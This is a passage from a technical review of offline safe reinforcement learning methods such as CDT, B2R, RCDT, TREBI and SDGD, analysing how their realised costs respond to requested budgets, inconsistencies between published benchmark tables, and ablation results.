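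Neither BCRL nor subtraction guarantees that every drive stays within the limit. At the junction, BCRL keeps the average cost at 10 by allowing a cost of 20 on half the drives. Subtraction would not prevent those overruns, because the busy road adds a cost of at least 20 whatever the controller does. To keep every drive within 10, the car would have to avoid the junction, and a controller can detect this only if it evaluates the worst outcome of crossing as well as the average one.

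## Experiments that vary the requested budget

The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict whether a model will exceed its budget or leave much of it unused on a given task. The direct way to find out is to train one model, run it with several budgets and record the realised cost each time. The CDT, B2R, RCDT, TREBI and SDGD papers all report tests of this kind, in very different levels of detail.

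### Response and calibration

The results form a curve of realised cost against requested budget. Here are four invented models, each tested at budgets of 10, 20 and 30.

| Model | Cost at 10 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Cautious | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Overspending | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Unresponsive | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A model responds to the budget if its cost rises when the user requests a larger one. It is calibrated if its cost is close to the requested budget, so that the budget gap is near zero. The overspending model responds fully, since each extra unit of budget adds one unit of cost and the correlation between the two is 1, but it violates every budget. The unresponsive model stays within all three budgets only because none of them is below 8.

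When the budget is a ceiling, a negative gap is safe, and the cautious model is acceptable. But it leaves half of the allowed budget unused, which matters if using more of it would have increased the reward. A cost curve therefore needs a reward curve beside it, and a mark at the largest cost in the training data, because the model has no recordings to copy beyond that point.

### CDT across the range of its data

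Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and ant-like robots run between boundaries or drive in circles. They kept the requested reward fixed, varied the requested cost, and averaged the results over three random seeds with 20 episodes each. For comparison, they trained a simpler imitator by multi-task behaviour cloning. During training, its network receives the current state and the total cost of the recorded episode. At run time, the user's budget replaces that total. The budget input does not fall as costs accumulate, so for a car with a budget of 10 it is the same whether the car has already incurred a cost of 9 or none.

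When the requested budget was within the range of costs in the dataset, the simple imitator partly adapted to it, while CDT's cost correlated strongly with the budget and stayed below it. The two methods differed more clearly when the budget exceeded the largest cost in the dataset. The imitator's cost rose sharply on Car-Run, and its reward fell on other tasks. CDT's cost levelled off, and its reward did not drop in the same way.

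This is good evidence that CDT's realised cost changes with the budget and stays within it on these tasks. It is weaker evidence of calibration, because realised cost can correlate strongly with the budget and still be far below it. In the main CDT test, with κ = 10, realised cost ranged from 4.5 on Car-Run to 8.8 on Drone-Circle, which left between 12 and 55 per cent of the budget unused. The low figure for Car-Run matters little, because exceeding the budget on that task brings hardly any extra reward.

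Levelling off is the safe way to handle an oversized request, but the budget then stops having an effect. If the highest-cost recording has a cost of 80 and the model never exceeds that, at least 40 of a requested budget of 120 goes unused. A budget below any cost in the data is more dangerous, because a model that levels off there exceeds its limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding violations altogether is still difficult for CDT.

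The training data also suited the test unusually well, because it had examples near almost any budget that a user might request. To collect it, the researchers trained a controller online under a cost limit that rose gradually, on most tasks from 5 to 80. On Car-Run, for instance, the limit started to rise at epoch 50 and reached 80 at epoch 400. The researchers then divided the reward–cost plane into a grid and kept a fixed number of trajectories from each cell, which thinned out the crowded regions.

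The training data may also contain fewer misleading labels than ordinary data. A recording with a cost of 40 often comes from a controller that was aiming for about 40, so the label reflects the controller's behavior as well as luck. Logs from a fleet of ordinary cars would probably contain thousands of harmless drives, a few serious crashes and little in between. The CDT curves do not show how well the model would interpolate across such a gap.

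### The same budget with a higher reward request

CDT's cost depends on both the cost request and the reward request, so a curve with a fixed reward request shows only part of that relationship. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the cost request and raised the reward request. They compared the full model with a version trained without the relabelled copies that pair impossible requests with safe drives.

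As the requested reward increased, the achieved reward rose and then levelled off. In the version without copies, the cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit, although the budget had not changed. The full model stayed within the limit even when the requested reward was very high.

Without the copies, two users could give the same model the same budget and incur different costs because one requested a higher reward. The budget label has an effect in that version, but the reward label can override it. The copies largely remove this problem on the tasks tested. Liu and colleagues still list badly chosen reward and cost requests among the factors that can harm CDT's performance, and anyone who measures a budget curve has to record the reward request used.

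### Asking for less than the limit

If a model tends to exceed its cost limit, the obvious remedy is to request less than the true limit. Su and colleagues tried this with CDT on four tasks, requesting 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the limit. They describe the four settings as separately trained variants, although CDT's published training procedure does not depend on the budget requested at run time. The table gives the realised cost divided by the true limit, averaged over three limits.

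| Task | Request 70% | Request 80% | Request 90% | Request 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| AntVelocity | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MetaDrive, hard roads, dense traffic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| MetaDrive, medium roads, medium traffic | 1.85 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.92 |

On CarCircle, CDT is close to calibrated. Its cost is 84 to 90 per cent of the requested budget in every column, and cutting the request by 30 per cent cuts the cost by 32 per cent. On AntVelocity, where an ant-like robot must obey a speed limit, the cost follows the request just as steadily but is only 55 to 59 per cent of it. On the hard roads, the cost also falls with the request, but the reward drops from 0.25 to 0.19.

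On the medium roads, the cost is nearly twice the limit and hardly changes when the requested budget falls by 30 per cent, so a safety margin of this size would not have helped. A policy that ignored its budget and always incurred a cost of about 33 would also score 1.92. We can't confirm from the averages that CDT behaved this way, but they show no sign that it responded to the smaller budgets.

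Su and colleagues conclude that a margin is an unreliable fix, which is fair for the medium roads. They attribute the failure to CDT's dependence on recordings near one particular cost. But on the other three tasks, CDT was already within the limit, and the margin lowered its cost further. On CarCircle, this barely reduced the reward.

### B2R at three budgets

The multi-budget version of B2R has the most detailed published figures for one model at several budgets. Multiplying its normalised costs by the budgets gives the following realised costs.

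| Task | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy roads, light traffic | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| BallCircle | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| AntVelocity | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

The cost rises with the budget in every row, but by very different amounts. On the easy roads, the first 10 units of extra budget raise the car's cost by 17.6 units, from less than half its budget to 12 per cent over it. On the other two tasks, the increases shrink at higher budgets. Raising the budget from 20 to 40 adds 2.2 units of cost on AntVelocity and less than half a unit on BallCircle.

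On AntVelocity, the robot earns almost the highest reward in the data at every budget, so a larger budget gains it little. On the easy roads, a larger budget raises the normalised reward from 0.70 to 0.86. On BallCircle, the rise is smaller, from 0.68 to 0.73.

The weak response probably comes from the low-cost trajectories that B2R keeps in its training data at every budget. Sharing one model between budgets does not explain it, because the BallCircle specialist trained only for a budget of 40 incurred a cost of 6.4, less than the 8.1 of the specialist trained for 10.

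The excess of 2.4 on the easy roads could be partly chance. Su and colleagues give no measure of spread for this test, but each figure is a mean over 60 episodes. If the costs of single drives had a standard deviation of 10, the standard error would be about 1.3, and any differences between the three training runs would add to it. However, their specialist also exceeded this budget.

Normalised cost can misrepresent such a curve. On the easy roads it goes from 0.48 to 1.12 and back to 0.70, which suggests that the car drives more carefully at the largest budget, but the realised cost rises throughout. Su and colleagues report a similar rise and fall for the main version of B2R, averaged over all the MetaDrive tasks. They suggest that the filter for the tightest budget removes many high-cost drives and so makes that model safer. That version uses a separate model for each budget, so its results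 do not show how one model responds to different requests.

Bai and colleagues evaluate one trained RCDT policy at several budgets and report a better balance of reward and cost than earlier methods achieved. Costs at each budget would be especially useful for RCDT, because a cost that rose with the budget would show that the label has an effect beyond that of the fixed cost penalty in training.

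### TREBI and SDGD

Lin and colleagues trained TREBI once for each dataset and tested it at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of a maximum budget chosen for the task. The tasks were a pendulum, a robot arm, three walking or running robots with speed limits, and two navigation tasks. None of the data came from controllers trying to limit cost. For some tasks, they used everything an unconstrained learner had tried during its training, and for the walking and running robots they used standard datasets of differing quality. Such data is harder to start from than CDT's, which came from a controller that worked under a cost limit throughout.

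The test is also stricter because it shows how cost varies across individual episodes. For each budget, a box plot shows the median, quartiles, mean and outliers of the normalised cost. TREBI kept most episodes within the budget on most tasks. The four other methods had a wider spread of costs and more serious violations, especially at low budgets, even though the researchers retrained two of them for every budget.

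Such plots can also show whether a model responds to the requested budget. The largest budget is five times the smallest, so the normalised cost of an unresponsive policy would fall to a fifth from one to the other. Boxes that stay at the same height, just below 1, would indicate good calibration. Lin and colleagues judge the plots by whether episodes stay within the limit, which suits their goal but doesn't account for unused budget.

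"Zero-shot" means something different for each of these models. TREBI's diffusion model never receives a budget in training, so all five budgets are equally new to it. CDT trains on cost labels from across the range of its data, so it interpolates when the requested budget is within that range. B2R was tested only on budgets it had seen in training.

Chen and colleagues tested a single SDGD model on four tasks at budgets of 10, 20 and 30. Its cost stayed within each budget, and its reward rose as the budget grew. Most of the other methods either exceeded the tight budgets or left much of the loose ones unused. The rise in reward suggests that SDGD drove differently when given a larger budget. Staying within the budgets would not show this on its own, because a model with the same low cost at all three would also have done so.

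Four tasks are a small sample, however. When Chen and colleagues ran SDGD on all 38 benchmark tasks with a budget of 10, it exceeded the budget on two, with costs of about 27 on PointCircle1 and 46 on DroneCircle. A planner that misses its budget by this much may still respond when the user changes the request, but the user can't assume the cost will stay within the requested budget.

### Changing the budget during an episode

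A budget may also change during an episode, for example when a car turns off a motorway into a street with a school. Chen and colleagues simulated a changing budget by raising the limit within an episode from 1 to 3 and then to 10. They tested SDGD, TREBI and CCAC on this schedule. CCAC learns a policy and value estimates that take the limit as an input. They concluded that SDGD kept its cost below the current limit and earned more reward as the limit rose.

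The limit only rose, so staying below it was an easy test. A planner that ignored both changes and kept driving as if the limit were 1 would have passed. The increase in reward is again better evidence that SDGD responded to the changes.

A falling limit, as in the school example, would be harder. Suppose a car has a budget of 10 for the whole trip and has incurred a cost of 6 when the user lowers the budget to 4. The car is already over the limit and can at best avoid further cost. If each stretch of road has its own limit, the count resets to zero at the start of each stretch, but the car may enter too fast to avoid a cost in the first few steps.

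Raising the budget during an episode poses a further difficulty for transformers. The published procedures for CDT and B2R only lower the cost label. A program could raise it, but only with care, because costs are never negative and so labels never rise within a training episode. For example, if a car has spent 4 of a budget of 10, its cost-to-go label is 6. Raising the budget to 20 would make the label jump to 16, and the jump would remain in CDT's input until it passed out of the ten-step window.

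The program can avoid this by also adding 10 to the older labels in the window. The input is then the same as for a car that started with a budget of 20 and has spent 4. This works for CDT if its data include such budgets. For a B2R model trained only for a budget of 10, a label of 16 did not appear in training, so it is a problem with or without the jump. TREBI does not have this problem because its networks never receive the budget.

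### Correcting the request

These experiments give much stronger evidence that the models respond to the budget than that their costs match it. Within the range of the data, cost or reward usually rises with the budget, and the mean cost usually stays below the budget. But the share of the budget that a model uses varies from task to task, and CDT hardly responds at all on the medium roads.

A model that misses its requested budget can still be useful if its costs at different requests have been measured, because the user can adjust the request to compensate. On the easy roads, B2R incurred a cost of 4.8 at a budget of 10 and 22.4 at a budget of 20. If the cost rises steadily in between, a request of about 18.6 should give a cost of 20. This adjustment can't make B2R incur a cost of 30 on BallCircle, where the cost curve is almost flat above 20. Correcting CDT on the medium roads would require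 a much larger change in the request than Su and colleagues tried.

Calibrating the requested budget against the actual cost requires test drives at several budgets, however, and some of them will exceed the limit. In a simulator, these drives use only computing time. On a real road, they mean running an unproven controller to find out how much harm it does, which learning from recorded data was supposed to avoid.

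## Benchmark comparisons at set budgets

Experiments that vary the budget usually cover only a few tasks. Benchmark tables cover up to 38, but they give only one reward and one cost per task, often averaged over several budgets. CDT has become a standard baseline, and its mean normalised cost ranges from 0.72 to 2.61 across four papers. A gap between two methods from different papers may therefore come partly or wholly from differences in how they were tested.

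### CDT in four papers

Two of the papers average over DSRL's usual three budgets for each suite, and the other two use a single budget of 10.

| Paper | Budgets | Tasks | CDT's mean normalised cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 10 | 5 | 0.72 | 5 |
| B2R | usual three | 38 | 0.99 | 21 |
| RCDT | usual three | 34 | 0.98 | 23 |
| SDGD | 10 | 38 | 2.61 | 16 |

Su and colleagues, who developed B2R, report average costs for CDT of 1.06 on SafetyGymnasium, 1.04 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.80 on MetaDrive. Bai and colleagues, who developed RCDT, report 1.09, 0.77 and 0.95. Averaging the individual tasks gives the overall means of 0.99 and 0.98 in the table. Both means are close to the budget of 1, but in the B2R paper CDT exceeded the budget on 17 of the 38 tasks, and very low costs on other tasks brought the mean down. Its score was 2.53 on CarCircle2 and 0.01 on HalfCheetahVelocity,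 where a two-legged running robot has to obey a speed limit.

The choice of tasks explains part of the rise from 0.72. Liu and colleagues originally tested CDT on only five of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. In the B2R paper, CDT stays within the budget on those five and exceeds it on the other three, with scores of 1.16 on BallRun, 1.07 on BallCircle and 1.78 on AntCircle.

All four papers include the original five tasks, which allows a closer comparison.

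| Task | CDT paper, budget 10 | B2R paper, usual budgets | RCDT paper, usual budgets | SDGD paper, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.44 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.57 |
| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1.06 |

The first and last columns cover the same five tasks at the same budget, but CDT meets the budget on all five in one column and on two in the other. The training data may have contributed to this difference, since Liu and colleagues recorded theirs with a single learning algorithm under a slowly rising cost limit, whereas the DSRL datasets come from several algorithms. But the two middle columns both use DSRL data and still differ by as much as 0.4 on a single task.

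### Reprinted scores and new runs

Two papers may report the same baseline score because both copied it from a third, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm it. Bai and colleagues retrained CDT with the code and settings its developers recommend. For the other baselines, they ran published code in some cases and reprinted scores from earlier papers in others. Su and colleagues also combine scores from the DSRL benchmark with their own runs, without labeling which is which.

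The CDT scores in Su and colleagues' main table are probably reprints, since they differ from CDT's full-budget results in their safety-margin experiment. On MetaDrive's medium roads with medium traffic, CDT has a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0.75 in the main table but 0.81 and 1.92 in the margin experiment, so it looks safe only in the main table. On the hard roads with dense traffic, its cost is 0.21 in the main table and 0.65 in the margin experiment.

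For several older baselines, the scores in the B2R and RCDT papers match to the second decimal on almost every shared task, which separate training runs would not produce. The B2R paper also seems to contain a copying error. It lists a Drone-Run score of 2.47 for BCQ-Lag, a method that penalizes cost, while the RCDT paper lists 5.54 and gives the 2.47 to a related method, BEAR-Lag. Both papers report an average of 3.11 for BCQ-Lag across the suite, which is correct only with 5.54.

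On SafetyGymnasium, CDT's mean score is 1.09 in the new run by Bai and colleagues and 1.06 in the B2R paper, but the two means cover different tasks. Bai and colleagues leave out the four tasks in which a robot has to press buttons, and CDT exceeded its budget on all four in the B2R paper. On the 17 tasks that both papers include, the B2R paper's mean is only 0.93.

Results on individual tasks differ more. Of the 34 shared tasks, CDT goes from unsafe to safe on four and from safe to unsafe on two. Its cost rises from 0.65 to 1.69 on PointPush2, in which a simple robot pushes a box, and falls from 1.16 to 0.62 on BallRun. Nine tasks are over budget in both papers, so the rerun still supports the general conclusion that CDT often exceeds its budget. But if two training runs of the same method can differ by 1 on a single task, a difference of 0.3 between two methods on that task is weak evidence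 that either is better.

### The budget of 10

Chen and colleagues, who developed SDGD, set a cost limit of 10 for every task, half the lowest usual budget for SafetyGymnasium. A tighter budget tends to raise normalised cost because the same cost is divided by a smaller number, which could explain CDT's score of 2.61.

CarButton2, in which a car-like robot presses buttons among hazards, shows that something else must be involved. CDT's score is 1.58 with the usual budgets and 12.87 with a budget of 10. Write c₁₀ for its realised cost at a budget of 10, c₂₀ at 20, and so on. The usual score then means that

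$$\frac{c_{20}}{20}+\frac{c_{40}}{40}+\frac{c_{80}}{80} = 3\times 1.58 = 4.74 .$$

Suppose only that a smaller budget never makes the robot incur more cost. Then c₁₀ is no larger than any of the other three costs, so

$$c_{10}\left(\frac1{20}+\frac1{40}+\frac1{80}\right)\le 4.74, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c_{10}\le 54 .$$

A cost of 54 would give a score of 5.4, but the published score is 12.87, which corresponds to a cost of about 129. For the same trained model to produce that score, the robot's cost would have to more than double when the user asked it to be more careful.

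The published results for CDT disagree even more clearly on HalfCheetahVelocity. The usual cost score of 0.01 implies that CDT's cost was below 4 at each of the three budgets, low enough to meet a budget of 10 as well. The SDGD paper reports a cost of 19. It also reports a much lower reward, 0.56 instead of 1.00, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data. Bai and colleagues' rerun agrees with the older figures, with a reward of 0.97 and a cost score of 0.04.

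By the same calculation, CDT's cost at a budget of 10 is higher than its usual score allows on 17 of the 38 tasks. Some of these excesses are small enough to be due to chance, but most are not.

The requested reward may explain the higher costs, since CDT's cost depends on both the reward and the cost requested. On CarButton2, the reward rose from 0.13 to 0.23 along with the cost, as expected if a higher reward was requested. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the reward fell while the cost rose, so a poorly trained model seems more likely there. In their comparison, Chen and colleagues don't report the reward requested from CDT, its training settings, or whether they ran the baselines themselves. The 2.61 figure is therefore a poor guide to how CDT responds to a tight budget.

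Su and colleagues ran their own strict test of B2R, with budgets of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other suites. They compared B2R with FISOR, the diffusion method that aims for zero violations, on six tasks.

| Task | Budget | B2R reward | B2R cost | FISOR reward | FISOR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 5 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
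| MetaDrive, easy roads, light traffic | 5 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| MetaDrive, medium roads, medium traffic | 5 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| MetaDrive, hard roads, dense traffic | 5 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| AntVelocity | 10 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

B2R met the budget on all six tasks and earned more reward on each. Its costs on BallCircle and AntVelocity, 4.9 and 9.9, were barely under the budget. None of the six is a task on which B2R exceeds the usual, higher budgets.

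### Scores of the newer methods

B2R, RCDT and SDGD have better cost scores than CDT in the papers that introduced them. The table also includes TREBI, which Chen and colleagues use as a baseline.

| Method | Budgets | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | usual three | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 35 of 38 |
| RCDT | usual three | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 29 of 34 |
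| SDGD | 10 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 36 of 38 |
| TREBI | 10 | 1.93 | 3.15 | 0.81 | 14 of 38 |

None of these papers tests B2R, RCDT and SDGD side by side. Bai and colleagues discuss B2R but leave it out of their comparison, and so do Chen and colleagues. Su and colleagues report the highest safe reward on 20 tasks and Chen and colleagues report it on 21, but the two groups compare against different sets of baselines.

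B2R and RCDT can be compared at the same budgets. On the 17 shared SafetyGymnasium tasks, B2R has a lower mean cost than RCDT (0.71 against 0.95) but also a lower mean reward (about 0.5 against 0.59). Their rewards on the other suites are nearly equal. However, the main version of B2R needs a separate model for each budget, whereas RCDT must meet all three budgets with one model. The 35 tasks on which B2R is safe are evidence that filtering and shifting the data work for a budget known in advance. The evidence on whether a single B2R model can serve several budgets is still limited to the small three-task experiment.

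Bai and colleagues chose one of RCDT's coefficients separately for each environment, while the baseline, CDT, ran with its recommended settings. Some of the improvement from CDT's 1.09 to RCDT's 0.95 on SafetyGymnasium may come from this tuning.

BC-Safe, a useful baseline, imitates only the recordings that stay within the cost limit and takes no cost label. In the B2R paper, it meets the budget on 31 of 38 tasks, compared with 21 for CDT and 35 for B2R. If only staying within the budget mattered, CDT's cost label would be hard to justify on this evidence. But BC-Safe earns less reward, averaging 0.18 on MetaDrive, compared with 0.42 for CDT and 0.72 for B2R.

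SDGD is safe on the most tasks, but it earns very little reward on some of them. On CarButton2, its cost is 0.62 and its reward is −0.05, which is less than the worst recording in the dataset earned. B2R scores similarly there, with a cost of 0.62 and a reward of −0.01. A robot that hardly moves would get scores like these, because it presses no buttons and seldom hits anything. SDGD's mean reward over all 38 tasks is 0.33, below CDT's 0.41, although CDT earns part of its reward by exceeding the cost budget.

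SDGD meets the budget on seven of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, but its score of 4.56 on DroneCircle raises its average to just over 1. TREBI's count of safe tasks depends heavily on the cut-off. Chen and colleagues give it 15 safe tasks, though only 14 of its listed scores are at or below 1. Another five lie between 1.03 and 1.16, so a tolerance of 20 per cent would raise the count to 19. The same tolerance would leave SDGD at 36. TREBI's larger failures, such as 7.39 on the speed-limited hopping robot and 6.17 on AntCircle, are far above either cut-off. Lin and colleagues reported better results for TREBI, but mostly on different tasks and data.

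### Where several methods overspend

Most of the methods fail on CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, two SafetyGymnasium tasks that are separate from the BulletSafetyGym task CarCircle. A car-like robot earns reward for following a circular route and incurs a cost when it crosses the boundary of a safe area.

| Method | Budgets | CarCircle1 reward | CarCircle1 cost | CarCircle2 reward | CarCircle2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
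| CDT, rerun | usual three | 0.49 | 1.78 | 0.61 | 3.45 |
| BC-Safe | usual three | 0.37 | 1.38 | 0.54 | 3.38 |
| B2R | usual three | 0.51 | 2.14 | 0.42 | 1.90 |
| RCDT | usual three | 0.57 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| TREBI | 10 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| SDGD | 10 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Su and colleagues attribute the violations to the datasets, in which high reward goes together with high cost and few recordings show the precise control needed close to the boundary. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because BC-Safe and B2R learn only from recordings that stayed within the budget and still exceed it. Imitating safe recordings is apparently not enough here, perhaps because small imitation errors take the robot across the boundary.

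TREBI and SDGD kept within a budget of 10 on both tasks, so the data supports policies that would also meet budgets of 20, 40 and 80. Both methods earned far less reward than the transformers, which suggests that the transformers exceeded their budgets while pursuing more reward than those budgets allowed. Requesting less reward might have kept them within budget, and this could be tested without retraining.

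AntCircle, where a four-legged robot has to circle inside a safe area, is also difficult. B2R and RCDT exceed the budget, at 1.36 and 1.19, while BC-Safe and SDGD stay just within it, at 0.96 and 0.98. RCDT also exceeds the budget on two navigation tasks, PointGoal2 (1.78) and CarGoal2 (1.62). B2R stays within the budget on both, at 0.68 and 0.66, but earns only about half as much reward as RCDT.

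SDGD exceeds its budget only on PointCircle1 and DroneCircle, which the transformers handle well. On PointCircle1, B2R scores 0.31 and RCDT 0.56 at their larger budgets. On DroneCircle, SDGD also has a reward of −0.09, so the drone neither flew the route nor stayed in the safe area. B2R has a reward of 0.57 and a cost of 0.34 there. With a budget of 5, half of SDGD's, B2R still has a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.58. The data contains good flights, so the failure must lie with SDGD's model or its guidance settings.

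### Violations behind a safe average

Most of these scores average over three budgets, which can hide violations, as in the earlier example of a policy with a constant cost of 30. A policy with costs of 18, 12 and 20 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40 would also count as safe, because its normalised costs of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.97. But a user who set a budget of 10 would get a cost 80 per cent above it.

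With the same budgets, a policy that always incurs the same cost c counts as safe if

$$\frac{c}{3}\left(\frac1{10}+\frac1{20}+\frac1{40}\right)\le 1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c\le 17.1 .$$

For the SafetyGymnasium budgets, the limit is 34.3. Either limit is about 70 per cent above the tightest budget.

At least one published average masks a smaller violation of this kind. B2R's score on MetaDrive's easy roads with light traffic is 0.70. In the appendix, Su and colleagues list normalised costs of 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 for the models trained for the individual budgets. The model for a budget of 20 exceeded its limit, which is shown only in the appendix. Most other tasks have no published costs by budget. Su and colleagues do plot B2R's cost at each budget, but only as an average over a whole suite, so low costs on one task can again offset a violation on another.

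An average above 1 is equally hard to interpret. RCDT's 1.19 on AntCircle is about what a policy with a constant cost of 20 would score. That policy would meet budgets of 20 and 40 but incur twice the allowed cost at a budget of 10. A policy that slightly exceeds every budget could get the same score.

Chen and colleagues' table doesn't have this problem, because each score refers to a single budget. But results at a single budget can't show whether the model responds when the budget changes. Publishing three costs per task instead of their mean would solve both problems without further experiments.

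### Episodes and seeds

Even a score for a single budget is a mean over episodes, and it allows a wide range of violation rates. Costs are never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[C>\kappa]\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\kappa} .$$

The normalised cost is an upper bound on the share of episodes that exceed the budget, so SDGD's score of 0.76 on CarGoal1 guarantees only that at most 76 per cent of the test episodes did. The true share could be zero, if every episode cost about 7.6, or 70 per cent, if most episodes ended slightly above the budget of 10 and the rest had almost no cost. The difference matters to an operator who cares about the cost of each journey.

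None of the four main tables reports the share of episodes that went over budget. The box plots that Lin and colleagues published for TREBI are still the best source on individual episodes. Su and colleagues name the violation rate as a metric in one of their side experiments on ways of shifting the cost labels, but the plot for that experiment shows only reward and cost.

The tables also leave out the spread between training runs. Most scores combine results from three models, or five for RCDT, each trained with a different random seed. If three models had costs of 3, 4 and 22 at a budget of 10, their mean would be 9.7 and the method would count as safe. Yet a user who trained it once would have a one-in-three chance of getting the model whose cost is more than twice the budget. Liu and colleagues show standard deviations in their plots of cost against requested budget, but not in their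 table. Su and colleagues state that almost all their experiments come with standard deviations, but their main table has only means.

Many scores are close to 1, and these are hard to interpret without the spread. Nine of RCDT's 29 safe tasks score between 0.95 and 0.99, and seven of SDGD's 36 score between 0.90 and 0.98. Each SDGD score is a mean over 60 episodes, so a standard deviation of 10 per episode would again give a standard error of about 1.3, or 0.13 on the normalised scale, before counting any differences between seeds. A task that scored 0.98 could then easily score 1.1 in a repeat of the test and count as unsafe.

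## Ablations that show which parts keep cost down

A model may stay within its budget because of the budget input, safe training data or some other part of its design. Researchers try to separate these effects with ablations, removing one component at a time and measuring the cost again. If the cost rises, the component was helping, but if it stays the same, the component may still work, since another part may have the same effect. For example, a cost label could look useless in a model trained only on safe drives but still matter in one trained on all drives.

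The CDT, B2R, RCDT and SDGD papers all contain ablations, but only the SDGD paper removes the budget input. Readers therefore have to compare several tables to infer how much that input contributes to the transformers' safety.

### A cost label alone

Liu and colleagues tested CDT with parts removed on their five tasks, using a cost budget of 10. They also tested a Decision Transformer with a cost label and none of CDT's other additions. Rewards in this table are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 100 is the highest.

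| Version | Mean normalised cost | Cost on Car-Run | Mean cost on the other four tasks | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CDT | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 82.99 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 82.48 |
| CDT without relabelled copies | 1.54 | 1.89 | 1.45 | 84.97 |
| CDT with a deterministic policy | 4.55 | 17.53 | 1.30 | 86.02 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost label | 4.42 | 11.83 | 2.57 | 86.37 |

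The Decision Transformer with a cost label exceeded the budget on every task, by amounts ranging from 32 per cent on Ant-Run to more than tenfold on Car-Run. It also earned the highest mean reward in the table. A cost label may lower the cost somewhat, but it is not enough to keep this kind of model within a budget.

Making the policy deterministic raised CDT's average cost more than any other single change, mostly because of Car-Run. The normalised cost of 17.53 on that task is about 175 units in a 200-step episode. Each step can add at most 1 unit, so the car was speeding or out of bounds for almost nine tenths of the episode. Its reward of 101.5 was higher than that of any recording, so it was probably driving in a way that the data did not cover. On the other four tasks, removing the relabelled copies was slightly more harmful than making the policy deterministic.

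CDT's stochastic Gaussian policy had a lower cost than the deterministic one on all five tasks. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that randomness limits the harm from wrong guesses about unfamiliar actions. However, the Gaussian policy also needs a different training loss, which may explain part of the gain. Running the trained Gaussian policy at its mean action would separate the two effects.

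Removing the entropy term made almost no difference on average. The cost rose from 0.85 to 1.07 on Car-Circle and fell from 0.83 to 0.64 on Ant-Run, but with three training runs, these changes could easily be chance.

### Imitating only safe drives

In the test by Liu and colleagues, BC-Safe (behaviour cloning on safe trajectories only) met the budget on all five tasks. Its mean cost was 0.39, and CDT's was nearly twice that. But BC-Safe's mean reward was lower, at 71.04 compared with 82.99 for CDT. About half of this difference comes from Drone-Run, where BC-Safe's reward was 32.73 and CDT's was 63.64.

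The researchers also applied plain imitation to four other selections from the same data.

| Recordings imitated | Mean normalised cost | Tasks within budget | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit (BC-Safe) | 0.39 | 5 of 5 | 71.04 |
| All | 1.03 | 3 of 5 | 78.80 |
| Close to the limit | 1.14 | 3 of 5 | 79.47 |
| Close to the Pareto frontier | 2.24 | 0 of 5 | 88.91 |
| High cost | 3.29 | 0 of 5 | 84.51 |

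The choice of recordings alone changed the mean cost more than eightfold. Imitating all the recordings, good and bad, resulted in lower cost than the Decision Transformer with a cost label. One likely reason is that plain imitation is not given a target reward, whereas a high target steers a transformer towards drives that often have high cost.

Imitating recordings close to the limit produced a cost of about 36 on Drone-Run, although the recordings had a cost of about 10. This fits the warning by Su and colleagues that small errors near the limit lead to violations. But imitating recordings selected the same way produced almost no cost on Car-Run and a normalised cost of 0.24 on Drone-Circle, so imitation errors can also make a policy more cautious than its examples.

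Unlike BC-Safe, CDT receives a return-to-go and a cost-to-go, and it uses a transformer with a ten-step memory instead of a small network. Any of these differences could account for its extra reward, so these comparisons don't fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that CDT does effective reinforcement learning rather than merely copying data.

### Filtering and shifting in B2R

Su and colleagues tested B2R on nine tasks, removing the filter, the shift of the cost labels and the rotary position encoding one at a time. They plotted the results and described them in words.

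Without the shift, the cost rose on almost every task and often exceeded the limit, for example on BallRun, CarCircle and AntVelocity, while the reward hardly changed. Filtering alone did not keep this version safe, even though all the training trajectories were within the budget. The cost probably rose because the labels used in training and testing didn't match. Most filtered trajectories cost less than 10 and start with a label below 10, but the user still requests 10, so the model starts each test with a label that few training trajectories have. A model without a cost label would avoid this problem, so the ablation shows that a mismatched label does harm, but not whether a label is necessary.

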